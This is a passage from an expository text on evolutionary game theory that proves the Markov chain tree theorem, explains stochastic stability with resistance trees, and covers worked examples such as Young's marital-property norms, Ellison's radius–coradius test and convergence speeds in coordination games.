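Each product on the left comes from a tree rooted at x, and the extra factor P(x, y) adds the edge from x to y. Every state then has exactly one outgoing edge, and the graph contains exactly one loop, which goes from x to y and back to x along the tree. Each product on the right comes from a tree rooted at y with the edge from y to x added. That graph also has one outgoing edge per state and a single loop through x.

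Every graph of this kind appears exactly once on each side. Removing the loop's edge out of x leaves a tree rooted at x, and removing its edge into x leaves a tree rooted at the state before x. Both sides are therefore sums of the same products, which proves the equation. If the total of the weights isn't zero, dividing each weight by it gives a stationary distribution.

In an irreducible chain, every weight is positive because each state x is the root of at least one tree whose edges all have positive probability. To build such a tree, we first attach every other state that can move to x in one step. We then repeatedly attach each remaining state that can move in one step to a state already in the tree. This eventually attaches every state, since every state can reach x.

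If the two workers never make mistakes, however, all the weights are zero. A tree rooted at both-high needs an edge out of both-low, and a tree rooted at any other state needs an edge out of both-high. Neither edge exists without mistakes, so we can't use the formula to choose between the two equilibria unless ε is positive.

This proof does not use aperiodicity. In *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains*, Biswas (2022) requires it only for convergence to the stationary distribution, and *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) drops it from the conditions of Young's theorem.

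The formula is older than its use in game theory. *Tree formulas, mean first passage times and Kemeny's constant* (2016) credits Leighton and Rivest with the name "Markov chain tree theorem" and describes the result as a probabilistic form of Kirchhoff's matrix tree theorem, which uses determinants to count the trees in a network. Betz and Le Roux report that Young relied on a proof of the irreducible case by Kohler and Vollmerhaus.

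### Inserting the powers of ε

In a regular perturbation, each possible transition has probability close to a constant times ε raised to its resistance. Multiplying along the edges of a tree T gives a product close to

c(T) ε^r(T),

where r(T) is the resistance of the tree and c(T) is a positive constant. A tree that contains an impossible transition contributes nothing.

The weight w(x) is a sum of finitely many such terms. As ε goes to zero, the terms with the lowest power of ε dominate, and that power is the stochastic potential γ(x). So w(x) is close to c(x)ε^γ(x), where c(x) is the sum of the constants of the minimum-resistance trees rooted at x.

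Let γ* be the lowest stochastic potential of any state. The total of all the weights is close to Cε^γ*, where C is the sum of c(x) over the states with γ(x) = γ*. Dividing one by the other gives

μ(x) ≈ (c(x) / C) ε^(γ(x) − γ*).

If γ(x) is above γ*, the share of x goes to zero at a rate set by γ(x) − γ*. If γ(x) equals γ*, the share converges to c(x)/C, which is positive. Every state's share therefore has a limit. As noted earlier, the limiting distribution is stationary for the unperturbed process, which completes the proof for trees on all states.

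The two workers' four-state chain provides a check. When mistakes are possible, each state is the root of four trees. Every tree rooted at both-high contains one mistake, which is needed to leave both-low, and the four products add up to ε(1 − ε)²/2. Every tree rooted at HL contains two mistakes, because both equilibria need an outgoing edge, and the four products add up to ε²(1 − ε)/2. The ratio of HL's weight to both-high's is ε/(1 − ε), which matches the ratio of their long-run shares found earlier by solving the equations.

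Dehlin (2009), in *Long-run behavior in games*, analyzes a chain in which the exponents differ more. Three people play a game in which matching on action A gives each a payoff of 2, matching on B gives each a payoff of 1, and failing to match gives 0. In each period, one of them revises her action in response to the current mix of all three actions, including her own. With probability ε she picks an action at random instead, so she chooses the wrong one with probability ε/2. If exactly one person is playing A, both actions have the same average payoff, and the reviser chooses each with equal probability.

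The state is the number of people playing A, and it changes by at most one per period. Each root then has only one tree, in which every other state moves one step toward the root.

| number playing A | product along the tree | resistance | long-run share | share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | ε²/36 | 2 | ε/D | 4.3% |
| **1** | ε³/12 | 3 | 3ε²/D | 1.3% |
| **2** | ε²/12 | 2 | 3ε/D | 12.9% |
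| **3** | ε(2 − ε)/36 | 1 | (2 − ε)/D | 81.5% |

Here D = 2 + 3ε + 3ε². Dehlin obtains the same shares by solving the balance equations. The lowest resistance is 1, so the theorem predicts shares of order ε, ε², ε and 1, which match the fourth column. At ε = 0.01, everyone plays A about 98 per cent of the time.

### From states to recurrent classes

Comparing trees on all the states quickly becomes impractical, because n states can have as many as n^(n − 2) trees for each root, which is more than two billion for eleven states. It is enough to compare trees on the recurrent classes, because the unperturbed process moves from every other state into some recurrent class with zero resistance.

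*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* notes that states in the same recurrent class can reach one another at zero resistance. The minimum resistance of a path from one class to another therefore does not depend on where in the first class the path starts or where in the second it ends.

To prove that these trees suffice, one can choose a representative state from each recurrent class and record the chain only when it visits one of these states. Betz and Le Roux use this kind of reduced chain to study perturbed processes. The recorded sequence is again an irreducible Markov chain. It omits time spent elsewhere but counts every visit to a representative, so it preserves the ratios between the representatives' long-run shares.

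We next find the order in ε of the recorded chain's transition probabilities. To move from one representative to another, the original chain must follow a path that avoids all the other representatives, and the path with the least resistance sets the power of ε. The chain may also wander in loops, but these change the probability by at most a constant factor. This is because the unperturbed process can reach some representative from any state. The noisy chain therefore reaches one within a fixed number of periods with probability above some fixed p > 0 for all small ε, so the expected number of loops is bounded.

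By the tree formula for the recorded chain, each representative's share is of order ε raised to its own smallest tree resistance minus the overall minimum. These trees use only paths that avoid other representatives, whereas the theorem also allows paths through them, but the minimum is the same in both cases. If the lowest-resistance path from class 1 to class 2 passes through the representative of class 3, the edge from 1 to 2 can be replaced with edges from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 2, which together have the same resistance. After all such replacements, every class still has a route to the root, so the earlier construction, which attaches states one step at a time, gives a tree made of these edges. Dropping the unused edges can't raise the total resistance.

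We still need to cover the other states in each recurrent class. The limiting distribution is stationary for the unperturbed process, so within a recurrent class it is proportional to that class's stationary distribution, which is positive at every state. So if the representative is stochastically stable, every other state in its class is too.

With two recurrent classes, each root again has only one tree, which consists of the edge from the other class. For the ten workers, the stochastic potential of all-low is therefore 4, the number of mistakes needed to leave all-high, and the stochastic potential of all-high is 6, the number needed to leave all-low. The difference of 2 is the exponent in the exact ratio (ε/(1 − ε))² found earlier.

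### Three norms for marital property

In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, Young applies the theorem to customs about who owns the property in a marriage. In eighteenth-century Britain, for example, people expected a wife to cede control of her property to her husband. His model has a class of women and a class of men, with k people in each. In every period each woman meets a man at random, and both propose an arrangement. If they propose the same one, they receive its payoffs, and otherwise they get nothing:

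| | women's payoff | men's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **women own the property (W)** | 5 | 1 |
| **joint ownership (J)** | 3 | 3 |
| **men own the property (M)** | 1 | 5 |

Each person keeps her previous proposal with some fixed probability. Otherwise she chooses a best response to what the other class proposed in the last period, except that with probability ε she proposes something at random.

A norm is a state in which everyone proposes the same arrangement. Without random proposals, the three norms are the only recurrent classes. From any state, there is a positive probability that all the men choose one best response and all the women choose one, possibly different. In the next period, all the women may keep their proposal while all the men switch to it, which produces a norm. With 24 people in each class, the process has 105,625 states, but applying the theorem requires comparing only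 the three norms.

Suppose everyone follows norm i, and a fraction p of the women start proposing norm i′ by mistake. A man who gets a_i from the old norm and a_i′ from the new one expects (1 − p)a_i from proposing the old norm and pa_i′ from proposing the new one. The new norm is a best response for him once

p ≥ a_i / (a_i + a_i′).

At that point all the men can switch without making a mistake, and then the women can follow. The transition can also begin with mistakes by men, and the resistance is the smaller of the two thresholds. Young expresses the resistance as a fraction of a class. The number of mistakes is k times this fraction, rounded up.

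| transition | fraction of men who must err before women switch | fraction of women who must err before men switch | resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W to J** | 5/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **W to M** | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **J to W** | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
| **J to M** | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| **M to W** | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| **M to J** | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/4 |

The easiest way out of an unequal norm begins with mistakes by the class that benefits from it. If women own the property and one sixth of them mistakenly propose male ownership, proposing it becomes a best response for the men, who get 5 under male ownership and 1 under female ownership.

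Three norms have nine rooted trees:

| root | edges | total resistance |
|---|---|---|
| **J** | W to J, M to J | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 |
| **J** | W to M, M to J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 |
| **J** | M to W, W to J | 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12 |
| **W** | J to W, M to W | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
| **W** | J to M, M to W | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
| **W** | M to J, J to W | 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 |
| **M** | J to M, W to M | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
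| **M** | J to W, W to M | 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24 |
| **M** | W to J, J to M | 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8 |

Joint ownership has a stochastic potential of 5/12 (10/24), and each of the other norms has 13/24, so joint ownership is the only stochastically stable norm. With 24 people in each class, the potentials are 10 and 13 mistakes, and the long-run share of each unequal norm is of order ε³. This result can fail if the classes are too small. With only two people in each, every transition takes one mistake after rounding, and all three norms tie.

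Each minimum-resistance tree rooted at joint ownership has only one edge into the root. In one such tree, female ownership leads to male ownership, which leads to joint ownership. A tree has exactly one edge out of each norm other than the root, and the lowest-resistance edge out of either unequal norm leads to the other unequal norm.

Joint ownership remains stable even if managing property together somewhat reduces the couple's total payoff. If each partner receives s under joint ownership, with s between 1 and 5, its stochastic potential is 1/6 + 1/(1 + s), and that of each unequal norm is 1/6 + s/(s + 5). The first is smaller whenever s² > 5, so joint ownership is stable for any s above about 2.24. At s = 2.5, for example, it is stable even though the couple's total payoff is 5, compared with 6 under sole ownership.

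Young warns against taking the example too literally, but he argues that the reason for the result is robust. A norm that leaves one class badly off is easy to dislodge, because a few mistakes by the other class are enough to make the badly off class prefer something else.

### Proving a result without listing trees

Listing all the trees works for three norms but not for a general result. Young instead takes the tree with the least total resistance for one norm and moves a few of its edges to build a tree with lower total resistance for another. He uses this to show that a norm can't be selected in large populations if another norm gives every class a strictly higher payoff. The result holds for pure coordination games, in which people get nothing unless they match.

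Suppose norm 2 gives every class a higher payoff than norm 1. The formula for the thresholds then implies that norm 1 is easier to leave than norm 2 for any given destination, and that norm 2 is easier to reach than norm 1 from any given starting point. If the minimum-resistance tree rooted at norm 1 contains an edge from 2 to 1, reversing that edge produces a tree rooted at norm 2 with lower total resistance.

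If the tree has no such edge, the edge from norm 2 must lead to some other norm, say norm 3. We can build a tree rooted at norm 2 by redirecting every edge that points to norm 1 so that it points to norm 2, and replacing the edge from 2 to 3 with one from 1 to 3. Each new edge has a lower resistance than the one it replaces. Norm 2 therefore has a lower stochastic potential than norm 1 when resistances are measured as fractions of a class. The same is true when they are measured in numbers of mistakes, once the classes are large enough for rounding not to matter.

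This argument does not apply to the workers' effort game, where a worker who chooses low effort gets 3 even if the other chooses high. In that game, all-low can be stochastically stable even though everyone prefers all-high.

Young also uses a longer exchange of edges to prove that the selected norm comes close to maximizing the worst-off class's payoff, where each class's payoff is measured as a fraction of its best possible payoff.

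### Why pairwise comparisons can mislead

When a game has several equilibria, the one that wins every pairwise comparison does not always have the lowest stochastic potential. Young mentions a coordination game in which the equilibrium with payoffs (6, 6) has the lowest stochastic potential, although the one with payoffs (4, 10) is risk-dominant.

Adding a third norm that pays (10, 1) is enough to produce such a reversal. Let A pay 6 to both classes, let B pay 4 to the first class and 10 to the second, and let C pay 10 to the first and 1 to the second. With 100 people in each class, the numbers of mistakes needed are:

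| from \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 38 | 38 |
| **B** | 40 | – | 29 |
| **C** | 15 | 10 | – |

B is easier to reach from each of the other two norms than to leave for that norm. Moving from A to B takes 38 mistakes and moving back takes 40, while moving from C to B takes 10 and moving back takes 29. Going through the third norm doesn't make any of these transitions easier. Yet the minimum-resistance tree rooted at A goes from B to C and from C to A, with a resistance of 29 + 15 = 44. The minimum is 38 + 10 = 48 for trees rooted at B and 67 for trees rooted at C. A is therefore the only stochastically stable norm, and the share of B is of order ε⁴.

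The direct comparison between A and B counts 40 mistakes for leaving B, because it requires the process to go straight to A. Moving from B to C takes only 29 mistakes, which saves 11. A tree rooted at A already needs an exit from C, and that exit can lead to A. Moving from C to A takes 5 more mistakes than moving from C to B, but this is less than the 11 saved.

Without C, the process would have only two norms, and B would be stable. Adding a norm can thus change which of the others is stable, even if the new norm is not stable itself.

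In some games, comparing pairs does give the right answer. Suppose every norm in a two-player pure coordination game gives both classes the same payoff. The easiest exit from any norm with less than the highest payoff leads to the norm with the highest payoff and requires mistakes by less than half of a class. Leaving the highest-payoff norm requires mistakes by at least half. The tree in which every other norm leads directly to the highest-payoff norm therefore uses the lowest-resistance exit from each of them and leaves out the exit with the highest resistance. No other tree can have lower total resistance when resistances are measured as fractions of a class. Michihiro Kandori and Rafael Rob had already obtained this result in 1995.

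### Ties and limiting shares

If several recurrent classes share the lowest stochastic potential, all of them are stochastically stable. Young gives an example with four norms that pay (23, 13), (23, 12), (40, 1) and (1, 20). The first norm is at least as good as the second for everyone and better for the second class. Even so, both have a stochastic potential of

23/63 + 1/21 + 1/24 ≈ 0.454.

In the minimum-resistance tree rooted at the first norm, the edges run from the second norm to the third, from the third to the fourth, and from the fourth to the first. The minimum-resistance tree rooted at the second norm is the same, but with the first two norms exchanged. The second class's preference for the first norm has no effect, because the first class switches in the transitions that differ between the trees, and it gets 23 from each of the first two norms.

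A chain can spend different shares of its time in states with the same stochastic potential. Suppose a chain has three states and makes each of the following moves with probability ε: x to y, y to x, y to z and z to x. Otherwise it stays where it is. Every tree has two edges, each with resistance 1, so all three states have a stochastic potential of 2. But x is the root of two trees, one in which y leads directly to x and one in which y leads to x through z, while y and z are the roots of one tree each. By the tree formula, the chain spends half its time in x and a quarter in each of the other states, for every ε up to one half.

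Stochastic potentials give only powers of ε, so they leave out this information and the constant factors that earlier gave the two workers' equilibria unequal shares. The theorem guarantees that the limiting shares exist and identifies which are positive, but computing the shares requires adding the constants of all the minimum-resistance trees on the full set of states. Betz and Le Roux point out that this sum can have an enormous number of tiny terms. Their method and the one in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* avoid it by simplifying the chain in stages.

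Solving the chain numerically at one small value of ε is an unreliable substitute. Betz and Le Roux explain that the equations for the stationary distribution become ill-conditioned as ε falls, because they have infinitely many solutions at ε = 0. Even an exact solution can mislead if two resistances are close. In the two-state chain with α = 1 and β = 1.01, the share of time in x goes to zero in the limit but is still about 47 per cent at ε = 10⁻⁶.

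## Finding the minimum tree and estimating waiting times

The number of trees grows quickly even when we compare only the recurrent classes. With ten classes, there are 100 million trees for each root. Standard algorithms find the minimum tree without listing them all, and in many games it is enough to compare how hard a class is to leave with how hard it is to reach. These two quantities also show roughly how long the process takes to get from one class to another, which can be so long that the long-run prediction has no practical relevance.

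### Computing the tree

We first find the resistance between each pair of classes by solving a shortest-path problem, with resistances as distances. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, solves a version of this problem with Dijkstra's algorithm, using logarithms of transition probabilities as the distances.

The algorithm starts from one state and gives every other state a provisional distance, which is the resistance of moving there directly. It makes the smallest provisional distance final, checks whether going through that state shortens the distance to any of the others, and repeats. Because resistances are never negative, a detour through a more distant state can't shorten a final distance. With N states, this takes on the order of N² steps for each starting point.

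The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which dates from the 1960s, then finds the minimum tree for a given root:

1. For every class except the root, choose the exit with the lowest resistance. If these edges form a tree, it is the minimum tree.
2. If some of them form a loop, subtract the resistance of each looped class's cheapest exit from all of that class's exits. Then merge the loop into a single class.
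3. Repeat the first two steps on the smaller graph until the chosen edges form a tree.
4. Undo the mergers. The edge that leaves a merged loop starts at one of its classes and replaces the edge that this class had inside the loop.

The subtraction doesn't change which tree has the lowest total resistance. Every tree has exactly one exit from each class other than the root, so the subtraction lowers every tree's total by the same amount. The steps around the loop then have zero resistance, so only the extra resistance of leaving it matters.

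In the previous section's example with norms A, B and C, A was stable although B won both of its pairwise comparisons. Moving from B takes 40 mistakes to reach A and 29 to reach C. Moving from C takes 15 to reach A and 10 to reach B. For a tree rooted at A, the edges requiring the fewest mistakes lead from B to C and from C back to B, which forms a loop. Replacing B's edge with one to A would add 40 − 29 = 11 mistakes, while replacing C's would add only 15 − 10 = 5. C's edge therefore goes to A, and B keeps its edge to C. The total is 29 + 10 + 5 = 44 mistakes, the same minimum found earlier by comparing trees.

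A simple version of the algorithm takes on the order of m³ steps when every class has an edge to every other, and faster versions take m². For ten classes, this is hundreds or thousands of steps for each root. One run can cover all the roots if we add an artificial root and give every class an edge to it, all with the same very large resistance. The minimum tree uses only one of these edges, and the class where that edge starts is stochastically stable. If several classes tie, this method finds only one of them.

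The harder problem is usually the number of states. Twenty players with two actions each have about a million action profiles, and forty have about a trillion. The tutorial *Introduction to Social Dynamics through Tree Surgery* runs a minimum-tree routine on nine players arranged in a grid, with 2⁹ = 512 profiles. A six-by-six grid would have about 69 billion. The tutorial warns that larger problems quickly become intractable because the running time is polynomial in the number of states rather than the number of players.

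### Bounds from the cheapest exits

For large games, reasoning about the minimum tree is better than computing it. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability ...*, introduced the radius of a class, which is the lowest resistance of any exit from it. A tree rooted at one class contains an exit from each of the others, so its resistance is at least the sum of their radii.

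With this bound, we can sometimes identify the stable equilibrium without listing every tree. In Young's model of marital property, the radius is 3/8 for joint ownership and 1/6 for each of the unequal norms. Any tree rooted at an unequal norm therefore has a resistance of at least 3/8 + 1/6 = 13/24. Joint ownership is stable because it has a tree with a resistance of only 5/12.

The bound is most useful when a tree attains it. Suppose a tree is rooted at the class with the largest radius, and each of its edges is the lowest-resistance exit from a class. The tree omits only the root's exit, which has the highest resistance of these exits, so no tree at any root can have a lower total resistance. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) gives sufficient conditions for such a tree to exist. For example, if the lowest-resistance exits form a single loop through all the classes, removing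 the edge out of the class with the largest radius leaves such a tree. With two equilibria, the tree is a single lowest-resistance exit, and Mohammadi and colleagues use this to find the stable equilibrium for their risk-sensitive players.

The grid tutorial shows how much of this can be done by hand. Each player has four neighbours, and the grid wraps around at the edges. A risky action yields 10 against a neighbour who also takes it and 0 otherwise. A safe action yields the same amount against every neighbour, say 6. The risky action is then a best response only if at least three of the four neighbours take it.

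If everyone plays risky, one player who switches to safe by mistake soon switches back. If two diagonal neighbours make this mistake, the two players who touch both of them now prefer the safe action, and the four form a stable two-by-two block. A single mistake next to the block then lets it grow by a whole row, and further single mistakes let it keep growing until everyone plays safe. So the all-risky state has a radius of 2, every mixed stable state has a radius of 1, and transitions that each use the fewest possible mistakes lead from all of them to all-safe. Leaving all-safe is harder because players keep playing risky only if each has at least three risky neighbours, which takes a band of risky players around the entire grid. On a large enough grid, all-safe therefore has the largest radius and is the only stochastically stable state.

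### Radius and coradius

The coradius of a class measures how hard it is to reach. Each other class has a path to this one with the lowest resistance, and the coradius is the largest of these resistances. By Ellison's simplest test, a class is the only stochastically stable one if its radius is greater than its coradius.

To prove this with trees, let X be a class with radius R and coradius CR, and let Y be any other class. Take the minimum tree rooted at Y. It contains an exit from X, which has a resistance of at least R. Remove this exit and add an edge from Y to X, which has a resistance of at most CR. Every class now leads to X, so the result is a tree rooted at X. Hence

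γ(X) ≤ γ(Y) − R + CR,

where γ is the stochastic potential. If R is greater than CR, X has a lower potential than Y. The long-run share of Y is then at most of order ε^(R − CR).

Ellison used the test to extend risk dominance to games with more than two actions. An action is ½-dominant if it is the only best response whenever at least half of the others play it. In a large, randomly matched population, mistakes by slightly less than half of the players are enough to make everyone else want to switch to it, whatever they were doing before. Moving everyone away from it takes mistakes by more than half. The radius therefore exceeds the coradius, and the population ends up at the ½-dominant equilibrium.

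The test is often inconclusive. In the example with A, B and C, leaving A takes 38 mistakes toward either of the other norms, so its radius is 38. Its coradius is 40, because getting from B to A takes 40 mistakes. Since the radius is smaller than the coradius, the test is inconclusive for A, even though A is stable.

The test succeeds here with the modified coradius, which subtracts the radius of each intermediate class on the path. Going from B to A through C takes 29 + 15 = 44 mistakes, and subtracting C's radius of 10 leaves 34. Going directly from C to A takes 15. The modified coradius of A is the larger of the two, 34, which is less than A's radius of 38, so A is stable.

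The subtraction comes from the same exchange of edges. When a path from Y to X passes through other classes, we replace their old exits with the edges of the path. Each old exit has a resistance of at least the radius of its class, so removing it lowers the tree's total resistance by at least that much.

Even the modified test can fail when trees give a clear answer. Suppose three classes have these resistances:

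| from \ to | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 3 | 10 |
| **Y** | 2 | – | 10 |
| **Z** | 5 | 6 | – |

The radii of X, Y and Z are 3, 2 and 5, and their modified coradii are 5, 5 and 10. No class passes the test, because none has a radius larger than its modified coradius. But the minimum trees rooted at X, Y and Z have resistances of 7, 8 and 12, so X is the only stable class. Applying the test to X and Y as a pair rules out Z, because leaving the pair has a resistance of 10 and reaching it from Z has a resistance of 5. The test doesn't show which of X and Y is stable, however.

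Levine and Modica (2016), in *Dynamics in stochastic evolutionary models*, describe a procedure that always gives an answer. They group classes into circuits, in which cheapest exits lead from every class to every other. X and Y form a circuit. Within it, the long-run odds depend only on the radii, so X is more common than Y by a factor of order ε^(−1). They then treat the circuit as a single class and calculate how much the cost of leaving it exceeds each class's radius, which is 10 − 3 = 7 for X and 10 − 2 = 8 for Y. They add the smaller number to both radii, which gives 10 for X and 9 for Y, compared with 5 for Z. The class with the highest total is stable, and the gaps of 1 and 5 match the differences between the tree resistances. The Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm uses the same subtraction, but this procedure gives the relative frequency of every class in a single pass.

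### How long it takes to leave

The radius also determines how long the process stays at a class. When a mistake moves it away, best responses usually bring it back within a few periods. It leaves for good only if it completes a whole escape path before this happens, and each attempt succeeds with probability of order ε^R. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected time to leave is of order ε^(−R). Levine and Modica prove upper and lower bounds of this order.

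Ellison also showed that if a class's radius R is greater than its modified coradius CR*, the expected time to reach it from any other state is at most of order ε^(−CR*). As Norman explains, Ellison used this bound to prove the stability test. If the process reaches a class in a time of order ε^(−CR*) and leaves only after a time of order ε^(−R), and R is greater than CR*, then it must spend almost all of its time there in the long run.

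Levine and Modica illustrate these times with five players who get 2 for matching on G, 1 for matching on B and 0 otherwise. Each period, one of them revises. With probability ε she picks an action at random, and otherwise she best-responds to the other four. It takes two mistakes to get from all-B to all-G and three to get back. All-G therefore has a radius of 3 and a coradius of 2. Solving their transition matrix for the expected number of periods gives:

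| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **from all-B to all-G** | 238 | 17,262 | ε^(−2) |
| **from all-G to all-B** | 4,522 | 3.4 million | ε^(−3) |

Making mistakes ten times rarer multiplies the wait to reach the stable state by 73 and the wait to leave it by about 760. These factors approach 100 and 1,000 as ε falls.

### The objection that the limit is too far away

The theorem describes play as ε goes to zero, but that is also when the process moves most slowly. The number of mistakes needed for a transition grows with the number of players. With a hundred workers in the effort game, leaving all-high takes 40 mistakes. If workers make mistakes in 1 per cent of revisions, the expected wait is more than 10⁵⁰ revisions per worker. So although all-low is the only stochastically stable state, a firm that starts with high effort will keep it for as long as the firm exists.

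Ellison (1993) raised this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, soon after the method was introduced. The paper found that history largely determines play in large populations that match uniformly at random. The theorem still holds, but for such a population the starting point predicts behaviour better than the stochastic potential does.

Small groups can be slow as well. Azomahou and Opolot (2014), in *Epsilon-stability and the speed of learning in network games*, simulate three players and find that the process takes more than 10⁸ periods to approach its long-run distribution at ε = 0.01, and more than 10¹⁵ at ε = 0.0001. These figures depend heavily on the unusual assumption that, at one of the equilibria, a player who makes a mistake picks the other action with probability only 10⁻⁵ in the first case and 10⁻⁹ in the second. Most of her mistakes therefore change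 nothing. The five players above, whose mistakes are spread evenly, need only about 17,000 periods at ε = 0.01.

### Evolution by small steps

The bound on waiting times uses the modified coradius, so a transition that needs many mistakes can still be fast if the process can stop at stable states along the way. If a transition needs ten mistakes all at once, the wait is of order ε^(−10). If the process can stop at a stable state after each mistake, each step takes time of order ε^(−1), provided the process doesn't usually slip back.

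The modified coradius subtracts the radii of the intermediate classes to account for the time the process spends in them. The process stays in a class with a radius of 3 for a time of order ε^(−3), which allows many chances for the next step to occur.

On the tutorial's grid, the change from all-risky to all-safe starts with two mistakes and then takes one more at each intermediate stable state. Each of these states has a radius of 1, which the modified coradius subtracts from the number of mistakes. The modified coradius of all-safe is therefore 2 on a grid of any size, although the total number of mistakes increases with the grid. The expected wait is of order ε^(−2), with a constant that can depend on the number of players.

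This works only if the game has suitable intermediate states. When each of the hundred workers responds to the whole population, there are none, because no state between all-high and all-low is stable.

### Local interaction

In many settings, people respond only to a few neighbours. Ellison's 1993 paper places players on a ring, where a small group can change without waiting for everyone else. Suppose each player responds to her two immediate neighbours. The risk-dominant action is then a best response if at least one of them plays it. Two adjacent players who adopt it will therefore keep playing it, and it becomes a best response for the players on either side of them. If two adjacent players adopt the other action while everyone else plays the risk-dominant one, both switch back, because each still has one neighbour playing the risk-dominant action.

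Ellison proved that the expected wait doesn't grow with the population. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) summarises the argument. Even if nobody outside a small stretch of the ring ever plays the risk-dominant action, everyone in the stretch is very likely to have adopted it after some number of periods T, which doesn't depend on the length of the ring. This happens in all the stretches at the same time, and any influence between them only speeds it up.

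Small, close-knit groups speed up change on other networks too. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) reviews results by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi, who found that change is slow on random networks when noise is low, and that adding distant links to a mostly local network slows it down. Diseases, by contrast, spread fastest through well-connected networks, because a disease needs only one contact, while a person deciding whether to coordinate looks at what most of her contacts do.

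*The speed of innovation diffusion in social networks* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) later gave an upper bound on the expected wait that holds for any network structure. This is useful because researchers rarely know the exact network, and people keep forming and breaking links.

### Noise that does not vanish

Kreindler and Young showed that change can also be fast when everyone responds to the whole population, as long as the noise isn't too small. In their model, two people who both keep the status quo each get a payoff of 1, two who both adopt an innovation each get 1 + α, and two who choose differently get 0. People revise their choices one at a time by the logit rule with precision β. If nobody has adopted yet, the person revising adopts with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which Kreindler and Young call the initial error rate.

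Let x be the share of adopters. A reviser adopts with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − (2 + α)x))),

so in a large population x rises when f(x) is greater than x and falls when it is smaller. When noise is low, f(x) equals x at three points. The population settles near the lowest one, where almost nobody has adopted, and can leave only through a rare run of mistakes. With more noise or a larger α, the two lower points move together and disappear. Adoption then rises steadily from zero until most people have adopted, and the time per person stays bounded however large the population is.

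If β is at most 2, which means an initial error rate of about 12 per cent or more, this happens for any positive α. If β is greater than 2, it happens whenever

α > (e^(β − 1) + 4 − e)/β − 2.

At an initial error rate of 5 per cent, an innovation that pays 81 per cent more than the status quo is good enough. At 1 per cent, under the formula it must pay about seven times as much as the status quo.

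If the innovation has twice the payoff and the initial error rate is 5 per cent, solving the equation for a large population gives about 13 revisions per person until half have adopted and 15 until 90 per cent have. Most of this time passes while adoption is around 12 per cent, where f(x) is only slightly above x. Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 revisions per person for error rates of about 5 per cent, similar to the waits in models with local interaction.

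This answers the objection only for populations with enough noise. Below the critical noise level, the wait again grows exponentially with population size. Above it, the status quo is no longer a resting point, so the change doesn't depend on the rare transitions that resistance trees describe. In this game both approaches favour the innovation, but for different reasons. Kreindler and Young point out that the noise doesn't have to come from mistakes. If people have different fixed tastes for the two options, the same equation describes their behaviour, and even modest differences can make the change fast.

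Ellison and colleagues give a more general condition. In their definition, a process converges fast to a set of states if, as the population grows, the time it takes to reach the set stays bounded and the probability of leaving the set's neighbourhood within any fixed time goes to zero. To prove that the process reaches the set quickly, they look for a quantity V that is never negative and falls on average by at least c per unit of time outside the set. V can't fall by more than its starting value, so the expected wait is at most that value divided by c. In Kreindler and Young's model, the share of people who have not adopted can play this role.

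The method also covers cases that the earlier proofs could not. In one, players on a ring respond to their two neighbours and to two people drawn at random from the whole population. The risk-dominant action is a best response if at least two of these four play it. Without noise, small clusters of players using that action (adopters) shrink from the edges and disappear. But if players choose the wrong action at a rate ε above 6.5 per cent, the process converges quickly to states in which the share of adopters exceeds 1 − 1.5ε, or 85 per cent when ε is 10 per cent. Some players first adopt the action by mistake, and once enough have done so, others start to see two adopters among their four.

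### The path of a transition

Although stable states are the roots of the trees with the least resistance, Levine and Modica show that the process follows the least-resistance path from one class to the next only in the last part of the move. Before it finally leaves a class, the process makes many excursions that return to it, and the mistakes in those excursions add up to far more than the minimum needed to leave. How often an excursion happens depends on its own resistance. Excursions with more resistance than the radius almost never happen before the process leaves, while those with less happen repeatedly.

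In the five-player game, all-G has a radius of 3. Before leaving all-G, the process falls to three G players and recovers on the order of 1/ε times. It may also fall to two G players, which takes three mistakes, and still recover. But the players are very unlikely to make four mistakes in a single excursion and then return to all-G.

The final crossing uses exactly three mistakes, so the number of G players can only fall or stay the same. It can't stay at two, because any player who revises there wants to switch, and keeping her action would be a fourth mistake. The crossing takes about 15 periods on average when ε is small, including at ε = 0.01, where the process first spends millions of periods around all-G.

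Levine and Modica apply this to the fall of hegemonies, meaning societies that control all the land in a region. In their model, a hegemony loses land only through unlikely events until it has lost enough to become vulnerable, after which it collapses easily. The most likely invader is a society of "zealots", which can be stronger than any stable society because its members ignore their own incentives. For the same reason, a zealot society can't last, and a stable society eventually replaces it. The model predicts no long back-and-forth struggle between the hegemony and the eventual winners before the fall, because each recovery by the hegemony would have to be followed by more unlikely losses. Levine and Modica compare this pattern with the fall of the Qing dynasty and the rise of communism in China, but they present the case as an illustration and leave a broader test to other work.

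## Games with a potential function

In some games, a single function on action profiles, called a potential function, describes every player's incentives. If the players of such a game follow log-linear learning, we can write a formula for the long-run share of time they spend at each profile, at any level of noise. We can then find the stochastically stable profiles from this formula, without comparing resistance trees.

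### One function for every player's incentives

A game is an exact potential game if it has a function φ that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of any player who changes her action alone:

u_i(a_i′, a_−i) − u_i(a_i, a_−i) = φ(a_i′, a_−i) − φ(a_i, a_−i).

Here a_i is player i's action and a_−i lists the other players' actions. The workers' effort game has such a function, with φ = 2 when both workers choose high effort, 3 when both choose low effort, and 0 when their choices differ. A worker who switches alone loses 2 if both were choosing high effort and 3 if both were choosing low effort.

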